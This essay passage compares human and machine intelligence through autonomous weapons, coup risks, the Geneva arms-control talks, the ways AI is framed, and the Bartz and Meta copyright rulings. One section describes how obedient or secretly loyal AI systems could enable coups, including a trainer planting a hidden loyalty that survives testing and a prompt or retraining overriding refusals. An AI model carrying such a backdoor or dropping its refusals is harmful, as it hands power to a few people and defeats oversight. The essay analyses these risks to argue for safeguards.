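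Soldiers also have to weigh the risk to civilians. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but they permit an attack on a military target that will also kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A soldier who would accept no risk of killing a family could never fire on a car. Like the machine, he needs some idea of how likely a bomb has to be before he fires. Sarma's argument is stronger when the soldier sees a child's face at the window and stops, whatever the odds. Engineers could make the machine stop when it detects a child, but Sarma would say that this is a rule for one case, and that a norm also covers cases nobody thought of.

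The third step is the weakest, because a trained system need not maximise the score it was trained to raise. Rewards shape a language model during training, but the finished model does not normally calculate a reward before each answer. Similarly, evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet it produced people who would die rather than betray a friend. Sarma accepts this about people, arguing that evolution built mechanisms that follow their own logic. The same could be true of a trained network, and researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

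The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 also contradicts one of Sarma's own examples. Sarma says that when an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm, the autopilot continues to optimise while the human pilot realises that she must stop relying on them. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected itself, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Sarma could answer that engineers had imposed this safeguard from outside, and would presumably say the same of Arkin's governor. But it makes little difference to the family in the car whether the mechanism that stops the gun is part of the optimiser or a separate program.

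### Which objections need a difference in kind

| Argument | Verdict on the checkpoint | Does it need the kind view? |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin | Use the machine if it really spares more innocent people | No |
| Responsibility | Nobody can fairly answer for the ten innocent cars | No, since it applies to child soldiers, who have human minds |
| Right reasons | Even the machine's correct shots are deficient in one respect | Yes, because it assumes that no machine acts for reasons |
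| Dignity, based on what machines can grasp | Nothing that grasps the value of a life decides to end it | Yes |
| Dignity, based on how the army behaves | The army gives the driver nobody's attention | No |
| Sarma | The machine has only a price for killing a family | Only for one type of design |

Sarma's requirements apply equally to people, machines and institutions. An optimiser could not meet them by optimising more, so by the strict definition a person differs in kind from an optimiser. But Sarma leaves open whether engineers could build a machine of another design that responds to norms.

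Someone who thinks human and machine intelligence differ only in implementation can still oppose autonomous weapons. She can argue that an army owes it to the people it kills to have a human answer for their deaths, or consider them before they are killed, however intelligent its machines are.

### Soldiers who might refuse

The checkpoint soldier can also disobey. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which explains why this matters beyond a single checkpoint:

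1. To seize power or keep it by force, a leader has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials.
2. Those people might refuse, so the leader needs a good deal of support.
3. Obedient machines could do their work.
4. So a small group could take power without that support.

In August 1991, for example, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed the plotters would have stormed the building. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. Someone who helps train a military system could make it obey him at a crucial moment, even if it had passed every test and appeared to serve the state until then.

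This argument requires only that the machines are competent and that a few people can decide whom they obey, so it doesn't depend on human and artificial intelligence differing in kind either.

One reply is that soldiers usually obey. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced and imprisoned him, and in June the 38th Army took part in an operation that killed hundreds of people, if not more. Refusal is an unreliable check, but a ruler does not know beforehand who will refuse, and that uncertainty can deter him from giving the order.

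Another reply is that developers can train models to refuse, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend training military systems to refuse to help with a coup. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The real figure is probably higher, because each commander watches what the others do. If copies of one model control all 20 units and respond identically, a 10% chance of refusal leaves a 90% chance that every unit obeys. But if good training raises the model's chance of refusing to 99%, the chance that every unit obeys falls to 1%, and the machines are a much better safeguard than the commanders.

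It would be hard to keep the refusal rate at 99% when the person who wants the coup runs the army. Sarma argues that training a model to refuse only gives refusal a high score, so a clever enough prompt can make obedience score higher. A head of state who could order engineers to retrain the model would not need such a prompt. Governments also try to change soldiers' consciences with drill and propaganda, but this takes months and many people notice. Generals have a legitimate reason to want an override, because a model that wrongly refused a lawful order during an invasion could lose the war, but whoever controls the override could use it in a coup. Any solution therefore has to prevent anyone from retraining or overriding the machines alone, for instance by requiring several institutions to consent.

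### What it would mean to disarm AI

Pope Leo XIV used the word "disarmed" when he presented his encyclical on AI in May 2026. He said he had chosen the word deliberately and mentioned the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*. He repeated the call on 30 October, shortly before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons.

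*Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Leo wants decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". He urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons and asked for independent bodies to examine decisions about AI and provide remedies for harm. He does not want to abolish AI, and he said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one that nobody can control. The comparison with nuclear weapons fits this position, since nuclear disarmament would remove warheads without closing power stations.

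Leo also called machines "tools, not persons". He gave the practical reason that legal personhood for AI could hide the people responsible and leave victims to confront a "faceless entity". Someone who rejects the encyclical's account of what AI lacks can still share this concern, which is close to Sparrow's.

Oversight works only if the overseer has time to think. Sarma warns that people who check a machine's output under pressure stop using their own judgement and only confirm that it looks right. If the tired soldier had three seconds to approve or reject each of the machine's decisions, he would probably approve nearly all of them. The army could then name him as the person who made those decisions, though he would have contributed almost nothing to them.

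In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, issued a joint appeal for a binding treaty. In the text, published by the ICRC, they say that the world is close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines, and warn that it will become harder to establish who is responsible for errors. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* points out that the appeal calls for prohibiting some weapons and restricting others, rather than for a blanket ban. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The checkpoint machine would probably be illegal under such a rule, however accurate it was.

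### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the previous review conference. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

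The United States and Russia still oppose new binding rules, saying that existing law is enough. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that by early September 2026 their opposition had raised doubts about whether that month's expert talks could agree on anything. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the experts adopted a weakened report, although a record number of countries supported negotiating binding rules.

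The next review conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the final night, the protocol became "an instrument", which might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. they were no longer in the text. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but attributes most of the specific objections on the last night to Russia.

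The Los Angeles Times reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but also described the glass as half full or half empty. The 2021 conference had also agreed to "elaborate" possible measures, which is a reason to expect little from the new wording. Campaigners say armed drones that can strike on their own are already in use in some conflicts, though the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed this when they made their appeal.

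The claim that existing law is enough is most plausible if only accuracy matters. The law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so it would rule out a checkpoint machine that could not tell bombers from families. But its duties fall on states and people, not on machines, and it does not clearly require a person to decide on each attack. Governments that want this requirement, whether for accountability, dignity or the possibility of refusal, would have to add it.

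They could do so outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 after talks within it had produced only limited rules. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States and Russia did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise bind them only if they joined.

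## How each side frames the comparison

Whether an armed machine at a checkpoint needs reasons for firing depends partly on whether we compare it to a soldier or to a bullet. The words we use can settle such a comparison before anyone looks at the evidence. When a language model translates a Polish letter into good English, one observer may say that it understood the letter and another that it generated a probable string of words. Both saw the same thing, but their descriptions imply different answers about whether the model understands. Similarly, the phrase "stochastic parrots" implies that models understand nothing, and "disarm AI" implies that AI is a weapon.

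People also dispute the name of the field. Bender traces "artificial intelligence" to a grant proposal that John McCarthy wrote with three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, and she denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies. Two of the field's other founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, preferred "complex information processing". That name would not have changed which theorems the programs proved, but fewer people might have asked whether the programs were intelligent.

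The choice of test can have the same effect. Hector Zenil of King's College London told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that his team defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction, which no human could achieve. Some newer models did worse on the team's test than older ones, although newer models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. People may therefore disagree about whether those models are more intelligent than their predecessors, depending on whether they trust the test or count solved problems.

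### Two opposite errors

People readily attribute human traits to things that aren't human, which is called anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described a chase, a conflict and an escape. One explanation is that mistaking a bush for a predator wastes only a moment, while the opposite mistake can be fatal. Grammar may reinforce the habit, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the same form as a sentence about a person who speaks.

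In this debate, anthropocentrism means demanding of machines what we do not demand of people, or treating the human way of doing something as the only real one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish two forms. One is concluding from a failed test that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental caused the failure. The other is dismissing the method behind a model's success because people would use a different one. Cameron Buckner adds a related mistake in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, which is to score machines against an inflated picture of human ability. A critic who says that Claude cannot really add because it misdescribes its own method is applying a standard that people also fail, as the shoppers did when they misdescribed how they chose their stockings.

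The same person can make both errors. They might mistake a chatbot's sympathetic replies for affection, then conclude that it cannot reason at all when it miscounts the letters in a word.

Neither label proves the other side wrong. Critics who say that people mistakenly attribute understanding to a machine have to show that the machine doesn't understand. Anyone who calls a requirement unfair has to show that intelligence can do without it, as Chen and colleagues must when they call the demand for a body anthropocentric.

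### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from psychologists who study babies and animals, and who have long had to make similar comparisons. Competence is the knowledge or ability inside a system, and performance is what the system does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker might say "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake even though she knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues that before we infer a difference in competence from a difference in performance, we should check whether the test imposed an irrelevant limit on one side.

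Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed people and image-recognition networks smaller and smaller pieces of photographs. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch that showed its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapsed when the patch became slightly smaller. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, and Ullman's team concluded that human vision works in a fundamentally different way. But the team had selected the patches by what people needed to see. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues selected patches by what a network needed, its accuracy collapsed just as suddenly (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, 2021). The apparent difference in kind was largely a difference in which parts of a picture people and networks relied on.

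In another comparison, people had the more limited view of the images. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks at a screen through eyes that blur fine detail. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a change, yet a network gives it an absurd label. Some of these alterations are too small for a screen to display. The errors seemed to show that networks process images in a completely alien way, but Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested networks that received pictures through a simulated human retina. The researchers could make these networks mistake a cat for a dog only by adding features that also looked doglike to people. People who saw the altered picture only briefly also tended to call it a dog.

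Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words but never mastered the grammar. That failure is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak.

Firestone's rule does not specify which limits are irrelevant. If a language model forgets yesterday's conversation, someone could call this a handicap and give the model a notebook. Someone else could say that forming lasting memories is part of intelligence and that the notebook hides a missing ability. To design a fair test, they would first have to agree on what it should measure.

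### Tool, alien, fellow or library

People usually picture a language model in one of four ways.

| Framing | What it assumes | What it encourages people to ask | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People supply the goals and answer for the results | Who is using it, and for what? | Choices that the system makes on the way to a goal |
| Alien mind | It has real abilities but works in unfamiliar ways | How does it do this? | How much it learned from human writing |
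| Fellow intelligence | It does the main things a human mind does | What else can it do, and how should we treat it? | Differences in how it learns and fails |
| Cultural technology | It passes on and reorganises what people have produced | Whose work is in it, and who profits? | Results that nobody had produced before |

Pope Leo uses the first framing when he calls machines tools, Mitchell uses the second, and the writer Robert Wright uses the third. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Wright says these machines are "a lot like the human mind" because they perform its core functions, even though nobody had to understand the brain to build them.

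Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, defend the fourth. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people don't think of it as a person. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik illustrates this with the folk tale in which travellers promise to make soup from stones, and the soup turns out well because the villagers keep adding carrots, onions and chicken.

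This framing credits the people whose writing a model needs, and it draws attention to how the model's owners share profits with them. Farrell and colleagues also conclude that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this, but that does not follow from the source of a model's abilities. A schoolgirl gets her language and most of her knowledge from other people, and she is still an agent. Farrell and colleagues would reply that she can observe a changing world, revise her picture of it and form new goals. But we can test models for those abilities, whatever we call the models.

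Recent mathematical results are also hard to reconcile with this framing. Nautilus reports that an amateur researcher, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve the roughly 60-year-old Erdős Problem #1196, and that the model supplied the main idea. That idea was not already part of accumulated human knowledge. Farrell and colleagues could answer that markets also produce prices that nobody knew beforehand. If so, a cultural technology can solve new problems, and calling a model a cultural technology does not show that it lacks intelligence.

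The framings are more compatible than they sound. "Tool" describes what people use a system for, "alien mind" how it works, and "cultural technology" where its abilities came from. One model could fit all three descriptions and still solve problems as well as a person. People go wrong when they treat a claim about one of these as a claim about another.

A framing also influences who has to prove what. In September 2026, Undark magazine published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, observes that the experts mostly assume by default that the two intelligences are fundamentally different. Bender, one of the five, says the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. Downes complains that the experts describe differences without explaining what produces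 them, and he suspects they don't know how people attach meaning to words. His own default is that the two are fundamentally the same, with limited differences due to what they are made of.

Downes has a point against the experts, but it also counts against him. If nobody knows how people attach meaning to words, nobody can say that machines do it the same way. Each side has assumed its preferred answer and asked the other for proof.

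### What the word "just" adds

Sceptics often say that a language model is just predicting text, and defenders sometimes reply that a person is just neurons firing. Both statements are roughly true without the word "just", which adds the claim that nothing more interesting is going on. That claim needs its own evidence. When someone writes to thank a friend, their neurons fire and they are also grateful. Similarly, a model that predicts text while working through an algebra problem may also be doing algebra.

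Experimenters can sometimes distinguish an impressive ability from a simpler one by creating a situation in which the two would give different results. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse Clever Hans was just watching his questioner, because Hans failed when he couldn't see the person asking. Mitchell describes a similar modern case in Quanta Magazine. An AI system seemed good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could also answer them when experimenters left out the diagrams. It had apparently found some link between the wording of the questions and the right answers.

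People who say that AI is "just predicting text" should name a problem that a reasoner would solve but a text predictor would not. Until they do, the phrase proves nothing. The reply that human brains are just firing neurons proves nothing either, because a snail's brain also consists of firing neurons, and snails can't do algebra.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics say the test never measured intelligence. Critics answer that the earlier tests were poor and that nobody could tell until a machine passed them.

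The history of computer chess supports the critics. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, who later supervised Mitchell's doctorate, predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue then beat the world champion but could only play chess. This showed that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence, so it would have been unreasonable to keep using it as the test. Exams for lawyers and doctors have a similar problem. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a Princeton CITP discussion between Narayanan and Mitchell, points out that a system that passes them may lack the other abilities we would expect.

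In 2021 Mitchell said that machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they were trained on. When Steven Strogatz reminded her of this in July 2026, she replied that she had been discussing a program that played an Atari game, and that she did not know how to apply the idea of transfer to a model "trained on everything". Her reply is fair, since a test of transfer requires something unfamiliar, but it leaves no clear way for a model to meet her old criterion. She did accept that a model had been creative when it combined two distant parts of mathematics to solve an old problem.

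When a critic replaces a test that a machine has passed, we can tell whether the new test is better or just an excuse by asking three questions. Can she explain what was wrong with the old test without mentioning that a machine passed it? Would ordinary people pass the new one? Will she say in advance what result would change her mind?

Enthusiasts change their standards too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Machines now beat doctors on some scan-reading tests, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Hinton's advice assumed that reading scans was most of the job, so an enthusiast who defends the prediction as being only about reading scans is using a narrower standard.

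### Two judges on reading and writing

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California considered whether AI companies could train models on books without the authors' permission. American law allows some unauthorised copying as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is easier to defend.

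In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (23 June 2025), Judge William Alsup compared Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Everyone reads texts and then writes new ones, he reasoned, and it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they remembered a book or drew on it. The authors who sued Anthropic also feared competition from works written with the models. Fortune (2025) reported that Alsup likened this to a fear that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. He held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

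Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy". He said that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He added that a model does not read as people do, because it predicts a missing word, adjusts itself and repeats this billions or trillions of times. But the ruling also describes models as learning to "understand language".

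Both judges found training transformative, but for different reasons. Alsup thought the model was like a reader, while Chhabria thought it was a tool with quite different uses from a book. Chhabria's framing of the market question favours authors. He said that training on protected books without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, but he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it gave no evidence that its models would flood the market for their books.

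Chhabria's point about the market does not require a difference in kind. If a school could teach every pupil to write a thousand good novels a day, novelists would have just as much to fear. The useful question is how many sales authors lose, which researchers can investigate without deciding whether a model resembles a child. The Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, stresses the speed and scale of AI writing. Authors Alliance replies in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) that, so far, AI seems to enhance human work more often than it replaces it.

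Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies of books. The comparison with people counted against the company here, because a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site also infringes copyright. Anthropic settled the case in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The settlement covers only past piracy, so it does not resolve the disagreement about training. Neither ruling binds other judges, and Chhabria's affects only the thirteen authors who sued Meta. It left open their separate claim that Meta had distributed their books.

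### Human-like for one purpose, a tool for another

In both cases, people on the authors' side themselves compared models to human readers. The authors suing Anthropic argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup answered that authors cannot forbid anyone to learn from their books. The authors also argued that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. In the Meta case, law professors who supported the authors argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading it, so the training had the same purpose as the book and was not transformative. But when the issue was the market, the Authors Guild welcomed Chhabria's refusal to treat training a model like teaching a person.

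AI companies also switch between comparing their models to people and calling them tools. The Authors Guild says they frequently argue that training is no different from teaching people. OpenAI has compared its models to a person who has read a book and put it down, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told American senators in 2023 to think of GPT-4 as a tool and not a creature.

These statements need not contradict each other, since a model could learn somewhat as a reader does and still serve people as a tool. But readers are allowed to learn freely from books partly because they have an interest in learning. A tool has no such interest, so a company that calls its model a tool has to appeal to its users' interests. If a company instead claims a reader's freedom for the model itself, it will have to explain why the model should not also have a reader's other rights.
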